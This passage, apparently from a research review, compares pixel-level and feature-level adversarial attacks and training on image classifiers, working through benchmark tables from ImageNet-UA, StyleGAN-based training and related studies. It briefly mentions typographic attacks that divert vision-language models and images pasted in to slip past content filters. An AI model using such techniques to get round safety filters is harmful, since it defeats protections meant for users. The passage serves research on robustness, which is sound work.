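| EfficientNet-B4 | Normal | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
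| ResNet-50 | Pixel-level, L2 | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50 | Pixel-level, L-infinity | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Pixel-level training helped enormously against fine changes, where the attack had to be 14 to 19 times larger than against the normal ResNet-50. Against coarse changes it did harm, and an attack about a third of the size was enough. (One sentence in the paper has the fine changes backwards. It refers to "lower average magnitudes" for the pixel-trained classifiers in the last six layers, where the table has higher ones. The conclusion that the sentence draws, that pixel-level training helps there, agrees with the table, so this is presumably a slip.)

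Dunn and colleagues suggest this happens because normal classifiers depend mainly on fine features such as texture. An attacker can change these within a pixel limit, so pixel-level training teaches the model to ignore them and use coarse features instead, such as outlines or the colour of the background. But coarse features can also be unreliable, and a model that depends on them more is easier to fool by changing them. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but it fits earlier work they cite, which found that pixel-trained classifiers got worse at handling artificial fog, another smooth change over a large area. On MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, pixel-level training again helped against fine changes but made no difference against coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues think coarse and fine features differ little in such small, simple images.

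They call pixel-level training "counterproductive" against coarse changes, and their results support this for attacks limited to the first six layers, but a real attacker can use any layer. When the attack could use every layer, it needed a perturbation of 35 or 36 against the pixel-trained models and only 4.2 against the normal ResNet-50. By that measure, the training helped a lot. But EfficientNet also reached 36 without adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 27 points higher than that of the better pixel-trained model.

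The perturbation sizes are rough. An attacker who can use every layer could choose to change only the middle six, so they should never need more than about 22 against the three stronger classifiers. The search ended at about 36, so it often missed the smallest perturbation that works. Each average also comes from only about 95 to 160 images. A gap as wide as 89 against 29 is probably real, but smaller ones might not be. Both pixel-trained models were also weak by current standards. The L-infinity one kept about 30% accuracy under attack at 4/255, roughly half the accuracy of the best models in Reznik and colleagues' list.

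### A test on faces

Qiu and colleagues made a similar comparison with their attribute-editing attack. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on a large collection of celebrity faces, to tell ten people apart, and trained a second version on PGD attacks with a limit of 8/255. The pixel-trained version recognised 86.7% of unaltered photos, against 93.3% for the normal one, and its accuracy fell to 46.7% under PGD with the same limit. When faces were altered with the attribute edits, the normal model got every one wrong and the pixel-trained version got 10% right, which is no better than guessing among ten people.

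This was a tiny experiment. The percentages are all consistent with a test set of 30 photos, which would make the comparison one of 14 correct answers against 3. The attacks also weren't matched in strength. PGD had to stay within the limit used in training, while the attribute attack could use any blend of the original and edited faces.

Changing hair colour alone also rarely fools a face recogniser. In the same researchers' face verification tests, edits made without searching for a harmful blend succeeded at most 0.31% of the time, even when a face counted as a success if any one of its 17 edits worked. Someone has to search for the blends that cause mistakes, so this result supports the premise about deployed systems only where there is an attacker.

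### ImageNet-UA

Both comparisons used one family of attacks. ImageNet-UA, the benchmark that Kang and colleagues built in 2019 and rebuilt in 2023, covers many more.

The 2019 version has eight attacks. The L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks directly limit the changes to pixel values, with L1 capping the sum of the absolute changes. The JPEG attack alters the numbers that a JPEG file stores for the image. The elastic attack warps the picture, and the other three cover it with fog, snow or a stripy texture called Gabor noise. The researchers trained 48 ResNet-50 models on 100 of ImageNet's classes, one for each attack at each of six strengths.

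Raw accuracies under two different attacks are hard to compare, since one attack may simply be stronger. The benchmark's score, UAR (unforeseen attack robustness), therefore measures a model against others that trained on the attack in question. Let Acc(A, εₖ, M) be the accuracy of model M under attack A at strength εₖ, and let ATA(A, εₖ) be the best accuracy at that strength among models that trained on A. Then

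$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

For the elastic attack, the six best accuracies were 85.9%, 83.2%, 78.1%, 75.6%, 57.0% and 22.5%, which add up to 402.3. Suppose a model that has never trained on elastic attacks gets 80%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% and 0%. These add up to 240, so its UAR is 100 × 240/402.3, or about 60. A score of 100 would mean the model did as well as if it had trained on the attack.

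The overall score is the average UAR over the six attacks other than L-infinity and L2. A normally trained ResNet-50 scored 14.0, with 86.7% clean accuracy. The table shows the results of pixel-level training, with limits on a 0 to 255 scale.

| Training attack and limit | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR, L-infinity | UAR, L2 | Average UAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
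| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

L2 training with a limit of 2,400 raised the overall score from 14.0 to 50.7, while clean accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.8%. This is good evidence against a strict version of the claim that adversarial training protects only against the attacks in the training set. The model became much more robust to the elastic, snow and Gabor attacks, which look nothing like an L2 perturbation. Fog was the one attack against which L2 training gave no substantial improvement. Still, for each of the eight attacks, the best of the 48 models scored above 80 and often above 90, so "mainly" in the premise seems about right. (Training on L2 and L-infinity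 attacks together, at twice the cost, brought the overall score only to 50.9.)

The results for L-infinity training are less encouraging. The overall score peaked at 42.3 with a limit of 4 and fell as the limit grew. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 increased the score against L-infinity attacks from 82.6 to 89.1 but lowered the scores against L2 and the other attacks. A developer who tested only with L-infinity attacks would therefore have picked the model trained with a limit of 16, which is worse overall. Most published robustness figures for ImageNet come from this kind of test, so they are weak evidence of robustness to feature-level attacks.

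The 2023 version has nineteen attacks, all designed by Kang and colleagues except the elastic one. The main score averages plain accuracy over eight of them at medium strength, so it isn't comparable with UAR. Four of the eight are JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor. The others are "wood", which lays rings like wood grain over the picture; "glitch", which greys the picture out, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar; "pixel", which makes parts of the picture blocky; and "kaleidoscope", which covers it with coloured polygons. In each case, PGD searches over the settings of the effect instead of the pixels.

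On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a normal ResNet-50 classifies 1.6% of attacked images correctly. L2 training raises this to 13.9% and L-infinity training to 10.0%, while clean accuracy drops from 76.1% to 56.1% and 54.5%. About 40% of the L2-trained model's gain comes from the JPEG attack, which is the closest of the eight attacks to a pixel-level one. The model gets only 0.3% under kaleidoscope, which puts solid coloured shapes on top of a photo and is the closest attack in this benchmark to pasting in an object. This suggests that pixel-level training may not stop the pasted traffic light from making a model classify a bee as a fly.

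Larger models gain more. With L-infinity training at 4/255, ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network from 2022, rises from 9.7% to 22.3%, and at least three-fifths of that gain comes from attacks other than JPEG. Its clean accuracy falls from 83.8% to 76.1%. The highest score in the benchmark is 27.7%, from DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on a huge set of unlabelled images, with no adversarial training. It gets 46.2% under the kaleidoscope attack, compared with 2.5% for the pixel-trained ConvNeXt. As with EfficientNet in Dunn and colleagues' test, a stronger ordinary model did at least as well as a pixel-trained one.

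None of the eight attacks adds a recognisable object or changes an animal's markings. Kang and colleagues left out attacks that need a generator because these are often hard to bound and can be unstable. The benchmark shows that pixel-level training offers partial protection against overlays and warping, but it does not measure protection against generator-based attacks.

### Newer attacks and larger models

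Collins and colleagues come closer to that question. Their attack steers a diffusion model towards pictures that combine features of the true class and the wrong one. It also averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image, so that fine pixel patterns count for less and visible features for more. With a normal ResNet-50 as the guide, the untargeted version of the attack had these success rates against other classifiers:

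| Classifier under attack | Training | Images misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Normal | 72.1 |
| Inception-v3 | Normal | 68.3 |
| ResNet | Pixel-level | 65.3 |
| Inception | Pixel-level | 66.8 |
| ViT-H | Normal | 45.3 |

Pixel-level training made little difference. When Inception-v3 served as the guide instead, the pixel-trained ResNet did slightly worse than both normal ResNets. ViT-H, the largest model in the test, was the hardest to fool. The pixel-trained models date from around 2018, though, and newer ones might do better. The success rate also counts every misclassified image, even though a picture that mixes a burger with a banana could fairly get either label. That probably inflates all the rates, but it doesn't obviously favour one kind of training.

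Jiang and colleagues tested a newer vision transformer trained on pixel-level attacks. An older attack that shifts an image's colours raised the transformer's error rate from 8.4% to 38.9%, even though the attacker had optimised the images against a different model.

Many systems that answer questions about images process them with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tested two CLIP encoders that had been adversarially fine-tuned at an L-infinity limit of 2/255. Both remained vulnerable to adversarial patches and L2 perturbations, probably because their training had covered only L-infinity attacks. If protection doesn't carry over even from one pixel-level limit to another, it seems unlikely to help much against pasted objects.

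The fine-tuning in that test was light. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a large CLIP model on pixel-level attacks from the start, using a web-scale set of images and captions. Their model did well by the usual measure, scoring 74.8% on ImageNet and 60.0% under an L-infinity attack at 4/255. The best of OpenAI's original CLIP models in the comparison scored 76.6% and 0%.

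Their results on unaltered but unusual images are mixed:

| Test set | OpenAI's CLIP (%) | Pixel-trained CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A: photos that classifiers tend to get wrong | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| ObjectNet: everyday objects in unusual positions and settings | 71.7 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-R: paintings, toys and other renditions | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch: drawings | 61.0 | 68.3 |

The pixel-trained model did better on drawings, which have little texture, and worse on difficult photos. This roughly fits Dunn and colleagues' explanation, but the support is weak because the two models also differ in size and training data. FARE, one of the methods for fine-tuning CLIP that Wang and colleagues tested, provides a cleaner comparison. It fine-tunes OpenAI's model on ImageNet photos. Raising its training limit from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos from 74.5% to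 70.8%, and on ImageNet-A from 40.6% to 23.7%. OpenAI's original model scored 70.8% on ImageNet-A. These photos were unaltered, so the results don't test feature-level attacks, but they suggest that stronger pixel-level training can make a model more prone to the kind of natural mistake that feature-level attacks imitate.

Wang and colleagues also connected their CLIP model to a language model, trained the combination on pixel-level attacks too, and then attacked it within an ordinary L-infinity limit. Writing appeared in the attacked images, although the attack was not designed to produce it. The training may have removed many of the weaknesses to meaningless patterns, so the most effective change the search could find was to draw something the model could read. If so, the remaining weaknesses are feature-level, and an attacker can exploit some of them within the pixel limit.

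A direct test would be to use a generator to attack both a large model trained on pixel-level attacks and a normally trained model of the same size and training data, then have people check the labels. Dunn and colleagues did this with ResNet-50s in 2020, but none of the later results above repeats it at scale.

### Failures in deployed systems

Written text is also the feature-level weakness most clearly relevant to systems in use. In a typographic attack, someone adds words to a scene, such as an "iPod" label on an apple, and the model relies on the words instead of the objects. *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes the weakness to CLIP's training on captions, and lists attacks that have caused misclassifications, bypassed safety filters and diverted vision-language models from their task. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu et al., 2026)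 reports that the problem is still widespread in CLIP encoders and the large models built on them. Researchers have extended the attack to driving scenes, using text that blends into its surroundings.

Older evidence comes from commercial face verification services. Qiu and colleagues' attribute edits, a feature-level attack, fooled one service 67.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the best pixel-level attack. On two other services, the edits succeeded 36.5% and 15.6% of the time, compared with 30.0% and 12.0% for the best pixel-level attack. The edits did better each time, but the margins were too small for a company to treat pixel-level attacks as the lesser problem.

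Nearly all of these failures come from researchers attacking systems to test them. One exception is that people paste pictures into pornographic images to get past content filters. Unaltered photos like those in ImageNet-A also cause mistakes without any attacker. So deployed systems clearly can fail in this way, but there is no good estimate of how often they do or how much harm results.

Training on BigGAN's patches might not help against typographic attacks, such as a misleading sign. These attacks work because a model can recognize written words, and the patches contain objects and textures rather than legible words.

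## How are feature-level attacks used in training, and does the model learn to resist them?

A developer can make a set of feature-level attacks once and fine-tune the classifier on it (train it further after it has learned its task), or keep making new attacks as the classifier changes. The developer usually mixes in unattacked images so that the classifier stays good at those. Both procedures can make classifiers much better at resisting the kind of attack they trained on. It is less clear how much of the improvement would remain if someone searched for new weaknesses, or why some of these classifiers also got better at ordinary photos.

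### Fixed sets and fresh attacks

A fixed set of attack images takes less compute because the developer runs each search only once, and it leaves time for a person to check the images. But the classifier may learn those images and little else. Suppose a developer makes 100 patches that cause a classifier to answer "fly", and most of them contain coloured balls. Training might teach the classifier that coloured balls don't mean "fly", or it might only teach it to recognise those 100 patches. The classifier would get a perfect score on the patches in either case. Even if it does learn about balls, it may have another weakness, such as to stripes, that the search missed because balls worked so well. The developer would need to run a new search against the trained classifier to find that weakness.

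To train on fresh attacks, the developer repeats the search for every batch, as in ordinary adversarial training. Memorising old patches then helps the model very little, since the next batch contains different ones. The drawback is that every attacked image requires a new search.

Jain and colleagues' experiments with rendering attacks give an idea of how much it matters whether a retrained classifier is tested on attacks against the original classifier or on new attacks against itself. They attacked a normally trained VGG-16 with three search algorithms and, for each algorithm, retrained the classifier with the attack images added to its training data. They then ran both tests on each retrained classifier. The table shows the percentage of attacked images classified correctly when the same algorithm was used in training and testing.

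| Search algorithm | Original classifier | Retrained, old attacks | Retrained, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps by the sign of the gradient | 52.9 | 93.6 | 79.7 |
| A variant of PGD | 65.7 | 94.6 | 91.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that works | 48.5 | 95.0 | 87.9 |

The retrained classifiers were less robust than their results on the old attacks suggested. In the first row, the error rate is 6.4% on old attacks and 20.3% on new ones. Most of the improvement still held on the new attacks, so the classifiers had learned more than how to handle specific images. Clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original 98.6%.

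This case may favour fixed sets because the attacks change only a few settings, such as an object's rotation, and a modest number of examples can cover most of the range. An image generator's latent contains thousands of numbers, so a fixed set of the same size would cover a much smaller share of the possible changes.

### Casper and colleagues' test

Casper and colleagues supported their proposal by citing a small test that used fixed sets of images. They chose five pairs of similar classes, and for each pair they made separate sets of channel, region and patch attacks. Each set had 1,024 images, half from each class, and they attacked half of the images. They then trained the network they had attacked on each set, as a binary classifier between the two classes. The table shows the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, after training on each kind of attack.

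| Pair of classes | Patch | Region | Channel | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great white shark / grey whale | 38 | 29 | 49 | 39 |
| Alligator / crocodile | 60 | 29 | 13 | 34 |
| Lion / tiger | 63 | 28 | 29 | 40 |
| Frying pan / wok | 68 | 39 | 32 | 47 |
| Scuba diver / snorkel | 69 | 36 | 42 | 49 |
| Mean | 60 | 32 | 33 | 42 |

Half the images of each class were attacked, so the network could not use the presence of a patch to predict the class. If only the lion images contained patches, the network could learn that any patch means "lion".

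However, the split doesn't stop the network from learning which patch goes with which class. The attacks are targeted, and the natural target for a lion picture in this test is "tiger". If Casper and colleagues chose the targets this way, every attacked lion carried a perturbation that pushes the network towards "tiger", and vice versa. The network could then classify the attacked images correctly by learning that a tiger-like patch means "lion". That rule would be useless outside the test, and it would misclassify a tiger with the same patch.

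The reported accuracies are probably for attacked images only, though Casper and colleagues don't say so. If half of the test images were unattacked, and the original network got nearly all of those right, its accuracy before training was at least about 50%. It could then have gained at most about 50 points, but four of the five patch gains are larger than that. The paper also doesn't specify whether the test images were the training images themselves, other images with the same perturbations, or new attacks against the trained network. If they were the training images, the network may have just memorised them, since it has millions of parameters and there were only 1,024 pictures.

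The test also has no reported clean accuracy, no held-out family, and no comparison with other kinds of training. Choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000, where an attacker can aim for any of 999 wrong answers. All 15 gains are positive and most are large, so the training clearly changed how the network handled these attacks, but the gains are weak evidence that it learned anything more general.

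### Generative Adversarial Training

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test with fresh attacks in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*. They used StyleGAN, a GAN that takes two sets of numbers at every layer. The style numbers control what is in the picture and how it looks. In a picture of a bedroom, for example, the style numbers in the early layers set the camera's viewpoint, those in the middle layers determine the furniture, and those in the last layers set colours and materials. The noise numbers add random fine detail.

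Each round of training works as follows:

1. Generate an image g(y, η) from style numbers y and noise numbers η.
2. Run the classifier F on it and note the class it considers least likely, c.
3. Move the style numbers, the noise numbers or both a small step in the direction that makes c more likely.
4. Generate the image again, and repeat step 3 until the classifier gives a wrong answer. If ten steps aren't enough, discard the image.
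5. Train the classifier on equal numbers of attacked and clean images, then go back to step 1 with the updated classifier.

For the style numbers, step 3 is

$$y^{(t+1)} = y^{(t)} - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{y}\, J\big(F(g(y^{(t)}, \eta^{(t)})),\, c\big)$$

where J is the loss for class c and ε is the step size. The update for the noise numbers has the same form, with a step size of δ. On LSUN, a collection of photos of scenes and objects, the researchers used ε = 0.004 and δ = 0.2. To get a wide range of changes, they attacked StyleGAN's layers in small groups, such as layers 1 and 2 and then layers 3 and 4.

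The ten-step cap is meant to avoid unrealistic images. It also implicitly limits the attack, because no style number can move by more than 10 × 0.004 = 0.04. That gives the developer a definite set S to train on, which Dunn and colleagues' growing limit did not. But the search stops at the classifier's first mistake instead of looking for the highest loss in S, and the cap excludes images that need more than ten steps to become attacks. On faces, style attacks took 7.3 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 3.0, so the cap probably excludes a noticeable share of face images. That share might grow during training as the classifier becomes harder to fool.

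Poursaeed and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. An Inception-v3 classifier sorted LSUN photos into ten kinds of scene and predicted gender in CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 high-resolution portraits. The third task was sorting the tiny images in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The other two were segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, and object detection, where it draws a box around each object. For these two, they used SPADE, which generates an image from a map of what goes where. They perturbed the numbers through which the map controls the image and trained on the images from the first ten steps of each search. The map itself didn't change, so it still provided the correct labels for segmentation.

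The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for detection, which uses average precision, a standard measure of how well predicted boxes match the real objects.

| Task | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (LSUN) | 88.9 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 |
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | 95.7 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 76.4 |
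| Segmentation | 67.9 | 69.1 | 2.7 | 60.2 |
| Object detection | 39.0 | 40.2 | 2.0 | 33.7 |

On all five tasks, the trained model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost under attack. The 0% scores before training are less informative than they seem, because the search continues until the model is wrong and discards images for which it finds no successful attack. If the researchers chose the test images this way, the original classifier would score 0% by construction.

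Poursaeed and colleagues don't report whether they made new test attacks against the trained classifier, which makes the 78.4% hard to judge. If they reused attacks made against the original classifier, the figure corresponds to the "old attacks" column in Jain and colleagues' results, and new attacks would presumably lower it. If they made new ones, the figure still depends on how many steps the attacker took. The number of steps is the method's only limit, so an attacker who took enough of them could probably fool the trained classifier too, although some of the images might no longer match their labels.

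More surprisingly, clean accuracy rose on all five tasks, by between 0.4 and 1.2 points. Each gain is small, and the researchers give no spread across repeated runs, so any one of them might be luck. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would rise about one time in 32. Weak attacks alone don't explain the gain. When the researchers trained on pixel-level attacks with a similar cap on the number of steps, clean accuracy fell on both LSUN and CelebA-HQ, by 1.1 points with at most five steps and by about half a point with at most two.

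### Why clean accuracy might rise

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) argue that pixel-level attacks usually move an image off the data manifold, but that some attacks stay on it. The data manifold is the set of images that could really occur, which is a tiny part of all possible images. A grid of pixels filled at random, for example, almost never looks like a photo or a handwritten letter. Researchers picture the manifold as a thin, curved sheet in a space with one dimension for each pixel value.

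To test this, they made a dataset of letters by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating characters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew exactly which images were possible. For each pixel-level attack, they looked for the nearest possible image of the same letter in the same font. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved almost directly away from the set of possible images. In a set of handwritten characters, some background pixels have the same value in every image, so an attack that changes them produces an image that could not occur in the data.

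An on-manifold attack is an image x̃ that the classifier f gets wrong even though the original label y is still the most probable one for such an image:

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y, \qquad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every other class } y'$$

Here p is the true probability of each label given the image. An image like this could have appeared in the test set, so the attacker has deliberately found an ordinary mistake. Correcting such mistakes should improve clean accuracy, much as adding difficult photos to the training data would. Pixel-level training makes the network learn about noise patterns that never occur naturally, as well as its real task. On the letters, a network with pixel-level training needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of a normally trained one.

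On-manifold training uses the min-max objective, but the change ζ applies to the generator's latent:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_n + \zeta);\, w),\, y_n\big)$$

The classifier's parameters are w, and z_n is the latent from which the generator, dec, reproduces training image n. Here η is a limit on the change (0.3 in the experiments), not StyleGAN's noise. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class to keep the labels correct, since a generator trained only on fives is unlikely to produce a six.

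The method substantially reduced test error on the letters, especially with few training images, and also clearly helped on handwritten characters. The benefit largely disappeared on faces and small pictures of clothing, where the generators were less accurate. It returned on clothing when the researchers replaced the generator with a search for rotations, shifts and similar changes that caused mistakes. Random changes of the same kind helped less. These results suggest that the poor generator was the problem. The researchers expected better generators to help more, and Poursaeed and colleagues' gains with StyleGAN fit that prediction.

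### Adversarial mixing

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, also found that clean accuracy rose, starting from real photos. Their method first finds a StyleGAN latent that reproduces a training photo. It keeps the coarse part of this latent, which controls things like pose, and replaces the fine part, which mainly controls colours, with that of a randomly generated face. It then follows the gradient to adjust the new fine part within a small range, to make the classifier more likely to make a mistake. If this doesn't cause a mistake, the method tries another random face, up to five in all. The classifier trains on the resulting image with the photo's original label.

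They compared this with random mixing, which swaps in the fine part of a random face without looking for a mistake. The next table shows clean accuracy on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photos, for four yes-or-no questions about a face. (They withheld the names of three attributes because of their sensitive connotations.)

| Attribute | Normal training (%) | Pixel-level, 4/255 (%) | Random mixing (%) | Adversarial mixing (%) |
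|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96.5 | 95.3 | 96.7 | 97.6 |
| Smiling | 90.2 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| Third | 83.5 | 81.4 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Fourth | 78.1 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 79.5 |

Adversarial mixing raised accuracy by 1.7 points on average and cut the error rate for smiling by 21%. Random mixing, which uses the same generator and photos, gave no gain on average. This is the best evidence that searching for mistakes can improve clean accuracy beyond what extra generated pictures do. It comes from a small network with five convolutional layers and images of 64 × 64 pixels, so it may not carry over to larger ones. It also doesn't show whether the network resists attacks, since these are scores on ordinary photos. (Gowal and colleagues write that pixel-level training consistently trades clean accuracy for robustness, but at this limit it improved the score for smiling.)

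A simpler experiment shows that the search is most useful when the variations that cause mistakes are rare, and that it can do slightly worse than random mixing when they are common. Gowal and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red, green or blue and trained a linear classifier, using StyleGAN to produce versions of each digit in other colours. When StyleGAN had learned from all three colours equally, random mixing reached 88.6% accuracy and adversarial mixing 85.1%. They think adversarial mixing may have done worse because adversarial training can be unstable. When 99.9% of StyleGAN's training digits were red, random mixing fell to 53.6% because it rarely produced a green or blue digit. Adversarial mixing stayed at 85.0% because the search could still find those colours.

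Some researchers left coarse features unchanged because altering them might change the correct label. Poursaeed and colleagues argue that coarse changes in style don't alter a label such as gender, and that capping the number of steps allows both coarse and fine changes to be used. Whether a coarse change preserves the label probably depends on the task. A change that leaves someone's gender clear could still turn a smile into a neutral expression, which would make the label wrong if the task is to classify expressions.

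### When clean accuracy falls

Feature-level training doesn't always help on clean images. Poursaeed and colleagues also trained on attacks made with Song and colleagues' 2018 method. That method takes a GAN with a built-in classifier and searches its latent space for an image that the built-in classifier labels correctly and the attacked classifier mislabels. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

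| Dataset | Clean, before (%) | Clean, after (%) | Attacked, before (%) | Attacked, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.5 | 98.2 | 12.8 | 84.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.8 | 96.4 | 14.9 | 86.4 |
| CelebA (gender) | 98.0 | 96.9 | 16.2 | 85.9 |

Accuracy on attacked images rose to about the same level as with Generative Adversarial Training, but accuracy on clean images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. On MNIST, the classifier's error rate on clean images more than tripled, from 0.5% to 1.8%.

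Poursaeed and colleagues attribute this to image quality, arguing that searching for images on which two classifiers disagree tends to produce poor ones. When they plotted the features that a separate network extracts from the images, the images from these attacks lay further from real faces than those from their own attack. This fits the manifold explanation, since a feature-level attack that leaves the manifold should have some of the same drawbacks as a pixel-level one.

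Wrong labels are another possible cause. When Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers, human annotators agreed with the intended digit on only 87% and 89% of the images, compared with 99.2% for Poursaeed and colleagues' LSUN attacks. If about a tenth of the attacked images don't clearly show what their labels say, training on them could easily lower clean accuracy by a point. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations, and the datasets and generators also differ. Both explanations give developers a reason to discard bad images before training.

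### Attacks or extra images?

Generative Adversarial Training also adds many new StyleGAN images of bedrooms and faces to the training data, and this variety might have improved clean accuracy even without any attack. Poursaeed and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the same number of unperturbed StyleGAN images, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the attacks.

Results from pixel-level training make this a serious possibility. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports better robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet when pixel-level training adds images generated by a diffusion model and uses that model's latent as an extra training signal. This is only indirect evidence, because the improvement is in robustness to pixel-level attacks, not clean accuracy, and comes from the images and the extra signal together. Gowal and colleagues'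 results with random mixing are evidence against the possibility, because on faces the extra pictures alone didn't help. But random mixing only changes the fine details of existing photos, whereas StyleGAN can generate new scenes, which could add more variety.

Extra training on ordinary StyleGAN images less easily explains the rise in accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 78.4%, unless many of the attacks were so fragile that almost any retraining would undo them. Attacks that stop at the first mistake may be this fragile, since they barely cross the boundary between two classes. This is another reason to make new attacks against the trained classifier.

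### Written edits as training data

Song, Go and Jung, whose attack searches over written instructions for editing photos, applied instructions that had worked on individual photos, unchanged, to 21,500 other photos from the same classes. A ResNet-50 misclassified 49.5% of the photos edited with instructions found by attacking a Swin transformer, and 33.4% of those edited with instructions written without feedback from earlier attempts. A normal ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of unedited ImageNet photos, so the instructions written without feedback raised the error rate by less than ten points, and the search raised it by another 16.

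A developer could therefore search for instructions using a few photos of each class, then reuse them on thousands more. Song, Go and Jung leave training on these edits to future work. Their instructions are class-specific, which could mislead a classifier trained on them. If every edited canoe in the training set has a snowy background and no other class does, the classifier may learn to label snow as "canoe". To avoid this, the developer could apply each instruction to photos of many classes, even where it doesn't cause a mistake.

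## Does the robustness extend to kinds of attack and image change not used in training?

A developer can choose which attacks to train on but can't control which ones people use later. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers that learned from earlier ads. The value of feature-level training therefore depends on whether its benefits extend beyond the generator used in training, to other kinds of attack or to unusual but unaltered photos.

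A classifier can do well on one of the following and badly on another:

- New attacks from the trained family: someone runs the same attack method again, this time on the trained classifier.
- Other attack families: someone uses a method that played no part in the training.
- Natural changes: the pictures differ from the training photos in weather, style or camera, but nobody has searched for mistakes.

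### New attacks from the trained family

In Jain and colleagues' rendering experiments, models kept most of their robustness against new attacks of the kind used in training, but those attacks adjust only a few settings. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) ran a harder test in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*. They trained StyleGAN on photos from ten broad ImageNet categories, then searched for the latent that best reproduced each of 76,680 photos. They replaced the photos with these reproductions, so every image in the new dataset has a known latent that an attack can change.

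A ResNet-50 was trained on attacks that move each number in StyleGAN's latent by at most 0.02, with five search steps per image. When attacked with 50 steps, it classified 27.5% of the images correctly, compared with 0.3% for a normally trained classifier. Its accuracy without an attack was 78.1%, so the attack still reduced it by about two-thirds.

### Attacks from other families

Poursaeed and colleagues trained an LSUN classifier on StyleGAN attacks, then tested it on four attacks from other families. These were PGD on the pixels, a spatial attack that warps the image slightly, a recolouring attack that shifts its colours, and a perceptual attack that can make any change that is small by a neural network's measure of visual difference. They compared the classifier with five others, each trained on one of these four attacks. One of the five used AdvProp, a form of pixel-level training that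 keeps separate internal statistics for clean and attacked images.

The table shows accuracy in percent, with italics where a model trained on the attack in question.

| Training | Clean | StyleGAN | Pixel (PGD) | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual | Published mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN attacks | 89.5 | *78.4* | 39.4 | 47.8 | 52.3 | 28.9 | 42.1 |
| PGD | 81.2 | 6.3 | *56.7* | 5.1 | 37.9 | 2.8 | 13.0 |
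| AdvProp | 89.4 | 7.8 | *57.6* | 6.0 | 38.5 | 3.5 | 22.7 |
| Spatial | 76.3 | 5.4 | 3.1 | *66.0* | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Recolouring | 88.6 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 0.4 | *60.7* | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Perceptual | 72.4 | 18.3 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 42.5 | *30.1* | 36.5 |

The published means are supposed to cover only the attacks that each model didn't train on. AdvProp's 22.7% includes the pixel attack, which it did train on, and without that attack its mean is about 14%. (The perceptual model's four figures average 36.8%, not 36.5%.)

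The means also cover different attacks for different models, so it's fairer to compare two models on the attacks that neither trained on. Against the spatial, recolouring and perceptual attacks, the StyleGAN-trained model averages 43.0% and the PGD-trained one 15.3%. The StyleGAN-trained model's lead over the perceptually trained one is much smaller. It averages 46.5% against 43.0% on the three attacks that neither trained on, and most of the difference comes from recolouring. Its lead in clean accuracy is larger, at 17 points.

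These results are the best direct evidence that feature-level training carries over to other families of attack. Against each of the four attacks, the StyleGAN-trained model was at least two-thirds as accurate as the best model trained on that attack, and against the perceptual attack it came within about a point.

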